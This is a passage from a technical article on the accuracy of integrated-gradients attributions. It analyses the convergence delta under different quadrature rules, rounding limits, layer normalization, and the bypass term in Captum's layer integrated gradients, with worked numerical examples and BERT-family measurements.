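$$g(\alpha) = \sigma\big(100(\alpha - 0.15)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This function is perfectly smooth, and the true change between its ends is 1 to six decimal places. But g′ is a narrow peak at α = 0.15. It is 25 high and only about 0.035 wide at half its height, and it is close to zero along most of the path. The right-endpoint rule gives these results:

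| Steps | Distance from the peak to the nearest point | Computed total | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.133 | −0.867 |
| 13 | 0.004 | 1.861 | +0.861 |
| 16 | 0.025 | 0.580 | −0.420 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.317 | +0.317 |
| 25 | 0.010 | 0.998 | −0.002 |
| 30 | 0.017 | 0.937 | −0.063 |
| 40 | 0 | 1.012 | +0.012 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.998 | −0.002 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.000 | below 10⁻⁶ in size |

With ten steps, the two points nearest the peak are at 0.1 and 0.2, where the slope is only about 0.66, so the sum misses most of the change. With thirteen steps, one point is almost at the peak, where the slope is about 24. The rule applies that slope to a whole thirteenth of the path, so this point alone contributes about 1.85.

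The error changes sign several times and doesn't fall steadily as the number of steps increases. It is smaller with 25 steps than with 30 or 40. The error formula for smooth functions isn't useful here because g′ is nearly zero at both ends of the path. For ten steps, the formula gives an error of about −0.0000015, but the actual error is −0.867.

The same example shows why δ is a better check than comparing two runs. Five steps also give 0.133, because only the point at 0.2 has an appreciable slope, and its weight is twice what it is with ten steps. Someone who doubled the steps from five to ten would see the same result and might conclude that it had converged. The error shows up in δ for both runs, because δ compares each result with the known change in output.

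A better rule doesn't remove the difficulty. Ten midpoints give 2.50, because one of them is exactly at 0.15. Ten Gauss–Legendre points give about 2.13 and twenty give about 0.64. Fifty are enough, giving about 1.004, but if the jump is ten times steeper, with 1,000 in place of 100, the same fifty points give about 4.8. Gauss–Legendre points are closer together near the ends of the path, so they handle a peak there relatively well, but in the middle they are further apart than evenly spaced points (about 0.031 compared with 0.02 when there are 50 points).

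*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) cites two existing explanations for noisy attributions in image models, very large gradients and rapidly fluctuating gradients. Either could produce such peaks in g′. How often real networks produce them has to be measured, and the next section covers measurements in language models.

Kinks cause a milder problem. Where the path crosses a kink in F, g′ jumps, and the resulting error is usually of the order of the jump's size divided by m, whichever rule is used. Captum's documentation gives the example ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 2). Along the path, the output is 0 until α = 1/3 and then rises with slope 3, for a total change of 2. With 100 Gauss–Legendre points, δ is about 0.0057, which is small but far larger than the rounding error that would be left for a polynomial of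 moderate degree.

The error also depends on where the kink lies. In another of Captum's examples, the kink is at α = 1/2. Gauss–Legendre points are symmetric about the middle of the path, so exactly half the weight falls on each side of the kink, and δ is about 0.00001 with 50 points.

### Absolute and relative delta

A δ of 0.05 is negligible if the output is a logit that changes by 8. If the output is a probability that changes by 0.06, the error is nearly as large as the quantity being divided up. The absolute delta depends on the units of F, and multiplying F by ten multiplies δ by ten as well. The relative delta removes the units:

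$$\delta_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{|\delta|}{|F(x) - F(x')|}$$

Dividing δ by the change in output makes results comparable between models and between choices of output. However, this denominator can be close to zero even when the model's output varies a great deal along the path. For instance, adding a fourth feature to the earlier product gives F = x₁x₂x₃ − cx₄, and every feature again moves from 0 to 1. The new term is linear, so every rule whose weights sum to 1 integrates it exactly. With ten right-endpoint steps, δ stays at 0.155 for any c, but the change in output is 1 − c. The relative delta is therefore 15.5% at c = 0, 155% at c = 0.9 and 1,550% at c = 0.99, and it is undefined at c = 1.

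The attributions of the first three features are equally accurate in all four cases. Each is 0.385 instead of the exact 1/3, and the fourth attribution is exactly −c. The relative delta grows only because it is divided by the difference between F(x) and F(x′), which shrinks. The same can happen with a classifier that gives the baseline text nearly the same score as the real one, for example because it defaults to the positive class when a text has no content. A very large relative delta is therefore a reason to look at F(x) and F(x′) before adding steps.

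The problem becomes worse when someone averages relative deltas over a dataset, since a single near-zero change can dominate the mean. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, avoid this by adding up the errors and the changes separately before dividing:

$$\frac{\sum_n |\delta^{(n)}|}{\sum_n |F(x^{(n)}) - F(x'^{(n)})|}$$

Here n runs over the examples. The measure comes from forecasting, where it is called weighted absolute percentage error. Suppose two texts both have δ = 0.01, and the output changes by 5 for the first and by 0.02 for the second. Their relative deltas are 0.2% and 50%, with a mean of 25.1%, but the weighted error is 0.02/5.02, or about 0.4%. The weighted error is more stable, but it can be low even when the relative delta is large for examples where the output hardly changed, such as the second text.

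Michiels and colleagues use the measure for a variant of integrated gradients that also credits a feature for its causal influence on other features. With 100 steps on synthetic data, the variant's weighted error was between 0.14% and 0.2%. It roughly halved each time they doubled the number of steps, which is the 1/m rate of the endpoint rules. Their δ combines quadrature error with the error from estimating some derivatives from differences between neighbouring points. Both errors shrink at a rate of 1/m, so the test can't separate them. For two datasets of gene activity, where changes close to zero were more common, they reported only absolute deltas.

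### The limit set by rounding

More steps can't always reduce δ to zero, because computers store numbers with limited precision, about seven significant digits in the common 32-bit format, float32. Captum's introductory page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, includes a toy network in which rounding is the only error left. Its gradient is constant along the path, so the quadrature is exact, but the two inputs still have deltas of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ and −4.8 × 10⁻⁷. The totals are about −3.15 and −5.42. In size, the deltas exactly match the gaps between neighboring float32 numbers at those values, so they are as small as they can be without being zero.

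Michiels and colleagues found the same limit when they ran ordinary integrated gradients on their synthetic data. Their model was a linear regression, whose gradient is the same everywhere, and the weighted error was between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻⁸. These values confirm that the code works, but they can't be used to estimate the error in a nonlinear network.

Rounding error depends on the size of the outputs, not on the difference between them. If F(x) is 1,000.1 and F(x′) is 1,000, float32 can only represent each output to within about 0.00003. That is 0.03% of the change, before any error from the integration steps or from rounding inside the network. The error is much larger in bfloat16, a 16-bit format used by many language models, in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. For a logit in that range, a δ of 0.1 may consist entirely of rounding error, which adding steps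 won't reduce.

Running the model in 64-bit precision lowers this limit but doesn't remove it in Captum, which converts the quadrature weights to float32. The weights then have relative errors of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. These errors are far too small to matter for an explanation, but they can confuse someone who is testing an implementation and expects δ to fall to 10⁻¹⁵.

### The 5% rule and the default settings

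The best-known standard for an acceptable δ is 5%, which Sundararajan and colleagues usually reached with 20 to 300 steps. They advised developers to check the sum of the attributions and add steps if the error is too large. The 5% figure is a rule of thumb based on the models of 2017, not a mathematical bound.

Documentation for later software gives similar advice without naming a percentage. Captum uses 50 Gauss–Legendre points by default and returns δ only on request. Its introductory page recommends more steps if the error is large but doesn't define "large". Google Cloud's documentation for its AI platform suggests starting at 50 steps and increasing gradually until the error is within the desired range. The platform's setting accepts at most 100 steps, so users can't reach the upper part of the 2017 range.

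For a smooth g′, fifty Gauss–Legendre points can be far more accurate than fifty evenly spaced ones, so a step count from a paper that used an endpoint rule doesn't carry over directly to Captum's Gauss–Legendre default, or the other way round. If g′ has peaks narrower than the gaps between points, neither set of fifty points is reliable.

Whether the result passes the 5% rule also depends on the step count the user tries. In the sigmoid example, the right-endpoint rule passes at 25 steps, fails at 30 with an error of 6.3%, and passes again at 40. When the points are too far apart, the error swings between positive and negative values as the step count changes, so δ can be close to zero by chance. Computing δ at two or three step counts that aren't multiples of one another makes this easier to spot.

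## The size and causes of the error in language models

In March 2024, Makino and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of the convergence delta in language models, which examined how much the delta varies from one text to the next. Sanyal and Ren had already tracked the relative delta in 2021 while adding points to their own paths. In the 2024 study, the error fell to within 5% of the change in output in about 100 steps for more than half of the texts. For a handful, the error was still larger than the change in output after 1,000 steps or more.

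### Measurements on BERT and RoBERTa

Makino and colleagues tested the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, each with a softmax classification layer on top. They used three datasets: AG News (news articles in four categories), 20 News (20 categories) and SST-2 (short sentences with a positive or negative label). For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, they drew 100 test texts at random. They used Tan's maximum-entropy baseline and computed the relative delta at 100, 300, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 steps. They apparently used the right-endpoint rule, since they leave the left-endpoint and midpoint rules to future work.

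They also looked for each text's "ideal step", the smallest step count that brought the relative delta within 5%. For BERT-large on AG News, about 60 of the 100 texts got there within 100 steps (the paper gives both "more than 60" and "nearly 60%"), and 98 within 1,000. The counts within 1,000 steps were similar elsewhere:

| Texts out of 100 | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
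|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 100 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| 20 News | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| SST-2 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 97 |

Only 14 of the 1,200 cases never reached an error within 5%, but the results at fixed step counts look worse. For BERT-large on AG News, several texts had errors above 100% even with more than 1,000 steps, and some errors were above 700% with 5,000 steps.

The table makes the method look more accurate than the other evidence does, because it defines the ideal step as the first step count at which the error falls below 5%, which may happen by chance. In the previous section's sigmoid example, the error is 0.2% at 25 steps but 6.3% at 30, so this definition would count the example as solved at 25 steps or earlier. Makino and colleagues show a real text whose error swings sharply as the number of steps increases, which gives it many chances to fall below 5%. The figure of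 98 texts is therefore an upper limit on how many would pass at 1,000 steps.

The errors above 700% are hard to explain by quadrature alone. With 5,000 equally weighted points, a single point could cause an error that large only if the slope there were 30,000 to 40,000 times the average slope along the path. A small denominator could produce such an error more easily. If F is the probability of a label, F(x′) is about 0.25 for the four categories of AG News and 0.5 for SST-2, because the model gives the labels roughly equal probabilities at the baseline. Any text that also gets roughly equal probabilities has F(x) close to F(x′), so its relative delta can be huge even though δ is small. Makino and colleagues report only the ratio, so the paper doesn't show how many of the outliers have this cause.

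At least some of the errors affect the explanation. The paper compares heat maps for three texts, each computed once at a fixed step count and once at the ideal step. The differences fall mostly on a few words, so a reader of the worse map would draw the wrong conclusion about those words.

### Spikes in the gradient

Makino and colleagues attribute the variation to the gradient, which is close to zero on most of the path and large only at certain positions that differ from text to text. For one text, the error was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870. When they plotted the gradient at both settings, the 870 points included a spike that was absent from the 270 points.

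This is the narrow-peak problem from the previous section in a real model, but their account of it is incomplete. They write that the error will be small if a sampled point coincides with the spike, but with few steps such a point can also make the rule overcount, as the right-endpoint rule did with thirteen steps in the sigmoid example. They also infer that texts with a small ideal step have narrower spikes. The opposite seems more likely, because quadrature samples a wide peak more easily than a narrow one, and a narrow peak that passes early probably does so by luck.

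The evenly spaced sum had a lower mean error than Gauss–Legendre quadrature throughout. This would make sense if most spikes lie well inside the path, where Gauss–Legendre points are sparser. However, the formula printed in the appendix puts the quadrature weight inside the argument of the gradient, where it shifts the sampled point instead of weighting the result. The comparison is still valid if that is only a misprint, but if the code does the same, the method tested was not Gauss–Legendre quadrature.

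### Results from newer models

Few later papers report δ itself, but Sinha Roy and Kundu do so for paths that bend towards real word embeddings. Their own method had median relative deltas between 15% and 31% on BERT and DistilBERT classifiers. Sanyal and Ren's method, which they ran for comparison, had medians between 30% and 72% on most of the same tasks and 110% for BERT on a set of long film reviews. The lowest of these medians is three times the 5% standard. Sinha Roy and Kundu don't tabulate the delta for the straight path, so it's unclear how much of the error comes from bending the path.

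For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* plots δ against the number of steps, with the embedding of the end-of-sequence token as the baseline. Qwen needed twice as many steps as the other models, and the paper suggests that architecture may explain this but does not test it. The settings were chosen from curves averaged over texts, which can look flat while δ is still large for a minority of texts. A flat curve also shows only that more steps no longer reduce δ, which may have levelled off at the limit set by rounding.

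The most detailed recent figures come from *XU-RS* (September 2026), which attributes a classifier's uncertainty about an answer to the words of the question. The classifier is a random-set model, which can assign probability to a group of answers without dividing it among them. Its uncertainty about one answer ranges from 0 to 1. The main method draws baselines and path positions at random. On four synthetic questions with ordinary prompts as baselines, the scores missed the required total by a median of 0.065, well above the paper's tolerance of 0.01.

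The researchers then switched to ordinary integrated gradients in 32-bit precision. For one question, they computed a separate integral from each of 128 baseline prompts, using 512 points for most and 2,048 for five. This brought the mean gap down to 0.004 and the largest to 0.025. As with BERT, a small fraction of the paths needed several times as many steps as the rest, but here the text stayed the same and only the baseline varied. So the difficulty depends on the whole path, not on the text alone, though one question is too little evidence for a more precise conclusion.

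The number format also affected the results. One attribution run on Llama-2-7B returned non-finite values in FP16, a 16-bit format with a narrow range, which more integration steps would not have fixed. The same run returned finite values in bfloat16.

Other recent work judges the step count by the final result:

- *LIG* (2026), which traces attributions within the layers of BERT-base, typically uses 32 steps.
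- *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) uses word attributions to detect texts that someone has altered to fool a classifier. For RoBERTa on AG News, one of Makino and colleagues' combinations, going from 10 to 100 steps raised the detector's F1 score from 0.803 to 0.839. Most of the gain came between 25 and 50 steps. The time per text rose from 0.043 to 0.296 seconds.
- *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses seven steps. Its main quantity, a difference in how similar two sets of attributions are, was 0.10 with three steps, 0.31 with four and 0.26 with seven.

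These checks may be enough for ranking words, but they provide little information about the size of δ. In the introspection study, the estimate declines slightly with each increase in the setting from four to seven, the largest setting compared, so it could decline further at higher settings.

### How much saturation can explain

Before 2024, the standard explanation for problems along the path was saturation, in which the output flattens well before the path reaches the input. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) measured saturation in three image classifiers, using logits, a zero baseline and 200 steps. Averaged over 2,500 images, the output completed 90% of its change after 28% of the path for Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19.

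The flat part made a surprisingly large contribution to the attributions. It accounts for only 10% of the change in output, so its attributions sum to very little. Yet for Inception-v3, their Euclidean norm was on average about 2.5 times that of the attributions from the steep part. The gradients in the flat part stay well above zero, but their effects cancel when all the pixels change together. *IG-Lens* calls this "sensitivity without response" and links it to regions of the representation space that training constrains only weakly.

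This cancellation hardly affects δ, which depends only on the slope g′ of the output along the path. In the flat part, g′ is near zero however large the separate gradients are. Saturation does affect δ by concentrating the change in part of the path, but only mildly in these image models. If 90% of the change happens evenly over the first 28% of the path, the slope there is 3.2 times the average and then drops to about 0.14 times the average. An evenly spaced rule can misplace that drop by at most about one step. The resulting error is up to 6% of the total at 50 steps but only 0.3% at 1,000. This much saturation could make a text fail the 5% rule with a small number of steps, but it can't produce the failures that Makino and colleagues saw beyond 1,000.

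If F is a probability, a softmax at the end of the network can further concentrate the change in F into a short part of the path. With two labels, the probability goes from 0.05 to 0.95 as the difference between the logits rises by about 5.9. If that difference rises steadily by 12 over the whole path, the transition takes up about half the path, which any reasonable number of steps can handle. To fit the transition into 1% of the path, the difference would have to rise at about 590 per unit of α. The softmax can therefore sharpen a jump, but only if something earlier in the network changes quickly. The same arithmetic applies to the softmax inside attention when the weight shifts from one position to another.

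### Layer normalization and the gradient

Layer normalization can produce such a jump. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) studied Gradient×Input, a simpler attribution method that multiplies each feature by its gradient at the input. The finite sum for integrated gradients reduces to this method with a zero baseline and a single step at α = 1. They asked whether the total of the attribution scores stays the same when the calculation passes backwards through one component of a transformer.

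For two components it does not. In an attention head, the total changes by a term that depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the vectors they weight. In layer normalization, nearly all of the total disappears. Writing R for a score, x for the vector that enters the normalization and y for the one that leaves it, their Proposition 3.2 is

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\,\sum_j R(y_j).$$

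The formula leaves out the learned rescaling and shift. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a variance of 1, the factor is about 0.00001, so about one part in 100,000 remains.

The error arises because normalization removes a vector's overall size. *Layer Normalization* (2016), which introduced the operation, lists this invariance among its properties. Gradient×Input measures how the output changes as the vector is scaled, and normalization makes that change almost zero. The effect is less exact in a whole network, because residual connections carry part of the signal around each normalization. Ali and colleagues still found a poor match between the summed scores and the outputs of two trained transformers. For one of them, an image classifier, the scores and outputs were almost anticorrelated.

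### From one gradient to the whole path

Integrated gradients has to recover the missing change somewhere, because the exact integral is complete. Proposition 3.2 also locates it. On a path from the zero vector, the point at position α is αx. If s is the standard deviation of x, then αx has variance α²s². The slope of the output along the path uses x where Gradient×Input at αx would use αx, so it equals the total score at that point divided by α:

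$$g'(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i R(\alpha x_i) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \alpha^2 s^2}\,\sum_j R(y_j).$$

Suppose the output is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the normalized coordinates. The scores of the y_j then add up to the output itself, which is

$$g(\alpha) = C\,\frac{\alpha s}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 s^2 + \varepsilon}},$$

where C is a constant that depends on the readout and the direction of x. Putting this into the previous line gives

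$$g'(\alpha) = C\,\frac{s\,\varepsilon}{(\alpha^2 s^2 + \varepsilon)^{3/2}}.$$

Almost all of the change in the output happens while α is of the order of √ε/s. The output reaches 71% of C at α = √ε/s, 95% at three times that value and 99.5% at ten times. After that, the vector keeps growing but its normalized version barely changes.

With ε = 10⁻⁵ and s = 1, that distance is 0.0032. The first third of a percent of the path contains 71% of the change, and the first 1% contains more than 95%. Fifty steps then give very different totals depending on where the rule puts its first points:

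| Rule, 50 steps | First point | Share of the change recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Left endpoint | 0 | 635% |
| Right endpoint | 0.02 | 2.9% |
| Midpoint | 0.01 | 18.4% |
| Gauss–Legendre | 0.00057 | 99.6% |

The midpoint rule has only one point near the steep stretch, and that point supplies 17.3 of the 18.4 percentage points. With 100 midpoints the sum recovers 52% of the total change, with 200 it recovers 90%, and with about 250 the error falls within 5%. The right-endpoint rule converges much more slowly because its error is close to g′(0)/(2m), the 1/m rate from the previous section, and g′(0) is 316 times the total change. It misses 16% at 1,000 steps and needs about 3,200 to get within 5%.

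Gauss–Legendre quadrature does well here because its points cluster at the ends of the path, where this change happens. Four of the fifty points lie below α = 0.014. This advantage disappears when ε is small enough. Some implementations set ε as low as 10⁻¹², which moves the change to around α = 0.000001, far below the first point. The same fifty points then recover less than 0.001% of the change.

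*LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on attribution for vision transformers, proves in general that under the right-endpoint rule, with a zero baseline and a fixed number of steps, the computed attribution through layer normalization tends to zero as ε does. The exact integral keeps its full value for every positive ε. Rules that sample the baseline itself instead overestimate the attribution's magnitude, because the slope there grows without limit as ε shrinks.

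### How far this applies to a real model

The calculation describes one normalization followed by a linear readout, and three features of a real transformer weaken the effect it predicts. First, the embeddings may be small. If s is 0.02 instead of 1, the change spreads over a distance of about 0.16, and fifty midpoints give a practically exact result. (Activations are often larger in later layers, which matters for the question of depth.) Second, BERT-type models add a position vector to each word embedding before the first normalization, so if the path changes only the word embeddings, the input to that normalization isn't zero even at a zero baseline. Third, the residual stream carries αx past the normalization, so part of the output can keep changing along the whole path.

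*XU-RS* reports a result that fits the theory. On the same four synthetic questions, with an output that ranges from 0 to 1, the median gap between the summed scores and the required total was 0.64 with a zero-embedding baseline, 0.065 with ordinary prompts and 0.014 with a closely matched prompt. A method that samples positions at random will rarely land in a very short stretch next to the baseline, and will overcount that stretch when it does. But the researchers did not isolate normalization as the cause or repeat the zero-baseline calculation with more points.

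Makino and colleagues did not use a zero baseline, so the calculation does not by itself explain their results. It can be extended to their case. Let σ be the smallest standard deviation that the vector has anywhere on the straight path, and let d be the standard deviation of the difference between input and baseline. The normalized vector then does most of its turning over a distance of about

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}{d}.$$

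With a zero baseline, σ is 0 and d equals s, which gives √ε/s again. For two unrelated vectors of equal size, σ is about 0.71s and d is about 1.41s, so the turning takes up roughly half the path. A sharp jump would occur at the first normalization only if the baseline and input vectors pointed in almost opposite directions, so that the line between them passed close to zero, which is unlikely for ordinary embeddings.

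The spikes Makino and colleagues found therefore probably arise deeper in the network, where the residual stream no longer follows a straight line and each block can amplify a rapid change from the previous block. They did not trace the spikes to a particular component.

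## Attributing to an inner layer

Integrated gradients can also start its path inside the network. **Layer integrated gradients** divides the change in output among the activations of an inner layer, such as the residual stream after the sixth layer, instead of among the input coordinates. Researchers use it to find which positions or neurons a prediction depends on. Many Captum users have applied it to text classifiers without thinking of it as a layer method, because attributing to token embeddings usually means treating the embedding module as the inner layer.

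The method brings a new source of error into δ, one that doesn't shrink as the number of steps increases.

### What Captum computes

The source code of Captum shows the calculation:

1. Run the model on the input x and record the layer's output, h(x).
2. Run the model on the baseline x′ and record h(x′).
3. Place m points on the straight line from h(x′) to h(x).
4. For each point, run the model on the original input x again. When the computation reaches the layer, a hook (a function that intercepts a layer's output) discards that output and substitutes the interpolated activation. The rest of the model continues from there.
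5. Take the gradient of the output with respect to each substituted activation, form the weighted average over the points, and multiply it by h(x) − h(x′).

An option applies the same procedure to the layer's input instead of its output. The default is again 50 Gauss–Legendre points.

Captum still measures δ against F(x) − F(x′), which it computes from two forward passes with nothing substituted. This comparison is valid only if the model's output goes from F(x′) to F(x) as the substituted activation moves along the line. The output ends at F(x), because the last activation on the line is the one the layer produces for x. But it may not start at F(x′), because in step 4 the rest of the model always runs on x.

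### The bypass term

Let G(h; x) be the output when the layer is set to h and everything else comes from x. If nothing is really replaced, G gives the ordinary output, so G(h(x); x) = F(x). With infinitely many steps, the proof of completeness applies to G along the new line, and the attributions sum to

$$G(h(x); x) - G(h(x'); x) = F(x) - G(h(x'); x).$$

Subtracting F(x) − F(x′) leaves

$$\delta = F(x') - G(h(x'); x).$$

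This is the **bypass term**, the difference in output between two runs in which the layer has its baseline value. In one run the rest of the model also has its baseline values, and in the other it runs on the real input. With a finite number of steps, δ is the bypass term plus the quadrature error for G, and more steps reduce only the quadrature error.

A toy model of one residual connection has F = h + a, where h is the residual stream and a is the output of an attention block. Between baseline and input, h goes from 0 to 3 and a goes from 0 to 1, so F goes from 0 to 4. Attributing the output to a alone gives an attribution of 1, because the gradient is 1 everywhere. Captum compares this with the full change of 4 and reports δ = −3. In the formula, h(x′) is the baseline value of the layer, which here is a = 0, so G(h(x′); x) = 3 + 0 = 3. Since F(x′) = 0, the formula also gives δ = −3. The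 relative delta is 75%, and it stays the same for any number of integration steps.

The attribution of 1 is still correct. Resetting the attention output to its baseline value while keeping everything else fixed would lower the model's output from 4 to 3, and layer integrated gradients divides this drop among the layer's activations. The δ of −3 measures how much of the change in the model's output bypassed the layer.

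The bypass term can also be zero by coincidence. If F = h × a with the same values, the output goes from 0 to 3. Attributing to a alone keeps h at 3, so a gets an attribution of 3 and δ is 0, even though the stream still goes around the attention block.

### Full cuts

The bypass term is always zero when the layer is a full cut, a set of activations through which all influence of the input on the output must pass. Once the program overwrites those activations, x can no longer affect the output, so G(h(x′); x) = F(x′) and δ contains only quadrature error.

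In a transformer that normalizes before each block, the common choices work out as follows:

| Activations overwritten | What can still go around them | Full cut? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding module, all positions | an attention mask that differs between input and baseline | yes, if the mask is shared |
| Word embeddings only | position or segment embeddings that differ | yes, if these and the mask are shared |
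| Residual stream between blocks, all positions | a differing attention mask | yes, if the mask is shared |
| Residual stream between blocks, one position | the stream at the other positions | usually no |
| Output of one attention or feed-forward block | the residual stream | no |
| Neurons inside one feed-forward block | the residual stream | no |

The attention mask is the list of zeros and ones that determines which tokens a position may attend to. It enters the model separately from the embeddings and affects every attention block. The exception in the fourth row applies after the last attention block, where information no longer moves between positions, so the stream at the position from which the model reads its output is a full cut by itself. In a translation model with an encoder and a decoder, the decoder's stream isn't a full cut for the source text, because each decoder layer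 also receives the encoder's output.

Module names can be misleading. In Hugging Face's implementation of BERT, `BertAttention` adds the residual stream back in and normalizes the sum before returning it, so its output is a full cut, unlike the output of its submodule `BertSelfAttention`.

Several layers can form a full cut together. Captum's question-answering tutorial attributes to the word, position and segment tables, which BERT adds together to make its embeddings (segments distinguish the question from the passage). Because the baseline's position and segment numbers differ from the input's, attributing to the word table alone would leave the other two as a bypass. Passing all three to Captum at once removes the bypass. A simpler run in the same tutorial attributes to the whole embedding module and uses the same position and segment numbers for the input and baseline. Its baseline is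 therefore different from the first run's, so the two runs divide different totals.

According to Captum's documentation, layers can be combined this way only if none of them produces the input of another. In a plain chain of layers, overwriting a later layer disconnects an earlier one from the output, so the earlier one can't receive attribution.

### Swapping input and baseline

A full cut has a symmetry that leads to a simple test. Write g(α) for the output along the line from h(x′) to h(x), and S for the computed sum of the attributions. If the user swaps input and baseline, the program follows the same line backwards. The output at position α is now g(1 − α), and its slope is −g′(1 − α). The new sum is

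$$\hat S = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, g'(1-\alpha_k) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, g'(\alpha_k) = -S.$$

The second equality holds if the points are symmetric, meaning that for every point α the rule also has a point at 1 − α with the same weight. Gauss–Legendre, midpoint and trapezoid points are symmetric. The change in output reverses its sign as well, so

$$\hat\delta = -\delta.$$

This is true for any number of steps, even if the integral is inaccurate, because both runs evaluate the gradient at the same activations. Apart from rounding, a δ of 0.2 in one direction becomes −0.2 in the other.

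Endpoint rules don't have this property. In the saturated example from the first section, five right-endpoint steps gave δ = −0.2. Swapping the input and baseline moves the five points, so the sum becomes −1.2 instead of −1, and δ is again −0.2.

When the layer is not a full cut, swapping x and x′ also changes the input that the rest of the model runs on from x to x′. The bypass term changes from F(x′) − G(h(x′); x) to F(x) − G(h(x); x′), and in general these are not negatives of each other. For F = h × a, attributing to a gave δ = 0 before the swap. After the swap, h stays at 0, so the attribution is 0, but the output changes by −3, so δ is 3.

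A model can pass the test even when the layer is not a full cut, as the additive model F = h + a does at a, with deltas of −3 in one direction and 3 in the other. Failing the test is more conclusive, because if the two deltas differ in size with symmetric quadrature points, something other than quadrature error must be involved.

### The DistilBERT case in issue 1413

A user reported such a difference in issue 1413 of Captum's GitHub repository. They were attributing the output of a DistilBERT classifier to its embedding module and found that a few cases didn't converge even with many steps. When they swapped the input and baseline, those cases converged. In the reported example, δ was −0.001 in one direction and 0.387 in the other, and neither changed between 300 and 900 steps.

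If every path from input to output passes through the embedding module, quadrature error under Captum's default rule can't explain this, because both deltas would have the same size. An endpoint rule could make the sizes differ, but its error would normally shrink between 300 and 900 steps. That leaves a path that bypasses the module, or a model that doesn't compute the same function every time. The following two explanations are unconfirmed inferences from the posted code and Captum's source.

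The better candidate is the attention mask. The posted code passes one mask with the input and another with the baseline. Captum overwrites only the embeddings, so every step of the integral uses the mask that belongs to the input, whereas the forward pass for F(x′) uses the baseline's mask. If the two masks have different values, the embedding module is no longer a full cut. Writing e and k for the text's embeddings and mask, and e′ and k′ for the baseline's, the bypass terms in the two directions are

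$$\delta = F(e', k') - F(e', k), \qquad \hat\delta = F(e, k) - F(e, k').$$

The first is the effect of changing the mask on the output for the baseline text, and the second is its effect on the output for the real text. They can easily differ in size, and neither depends on the number of steps. For example, a mask that hides padding could greatly change the output for a text made of padding, but barely change it for the real text if the classifier gives nearly the same probability with and without the hidden words.

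The small number of failures fits this explanation less well. If the baselines contain only padding and special tokens, the first term depends on the length of the text and the chosen label but not on the words, so a mask difference that applied to every text should have caused failures in most cases. The explanation would work better if the masks differed only for some texts, for example because of how the code padded them.

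Active dropout is the rival explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with a δ that stayed the same from 300 to 900 steps. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, and if a user forgets to turn it off, two runs on the same text give different outputs. Captum computes F(x) and F(x′) in their own forward passes, so their random errors would end up in δ and more steps wouldn't average them out. δ should then vary from run to run. Dropout would also affect most texts.

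Two further runs could distinguish between these explanations. If dropout is active, repeating the identical call would change δ. Using one mask for both texts, as Captum's BERT tutorial does, would remove the mask as a bypass, so if δ stayed at 0.387, the mask explanation would be wrong.

### Conductance keeps the original path

Layer integrated gradients draws a new line in the space of activations. An older method, **conductance**, stays on the original path from x′ to x and asks how much of the change in output flows through each neuron on the way. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, split the gradient for each input feature with the chain rule and kept only the part that passes through a neuron y:

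$$\mathrm{Cond}_y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

All the derivatives are evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′). In this form, the calculation requires the gradient of every neuron with respect to every input feature. It scaled so poorly that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments on an image network to 100 images.

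Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed most of that work. Moving the sum inside the integral collects the terms (x_i − x′_i) ∂y/∂x_i, and by the chain rule these add up to dy/dα, the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the path. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Cond}_y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

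Conductance is a path method, as described in the section on completeness, applied to the layer's activations instead of the input. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activations trace a curve from h(x′) to h(x), and conductance integrates along that curve. Layer integrated gradients integrates along the straight line from h(x′) to h(x) instead.

Dhamdhere and colleagues state that the conductances of any single hidden layer sum to F(x) − F(x′). They prove this by writing the gradient for each input feature as a sum over the layer's neurons, which is valid only if the input affects the output entirely through those neurons. They tested the method on convolutional networks without a residual stream, where this condition is easy to meet. In a transformer, meeting it again requires a full cut. In the toy model F = h + a, with h and a rising steadily along the path, the conductance of a is 1 and δ is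 −3, as for layer integrated gradients.

The two methods differ even for this kind of layer when activations interact. Suppose two attention heads in the same layer have outputs u and v that both rise steadily from 0 to 1, and F = uv. Conductance gives each head 1/2, just as the straight path did for x₁x₂. Layer integrated gradients on u alone keeps v at its final value of 1 and gives u an attribution of 1. A separate run on v gives it an attribution of 1 too. Both runs have δ = 0, yet the two attributions add up to twice the change in output. Passing both heads to Captum together gives each 1/2 again.

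### Captum's finite sum for conductance

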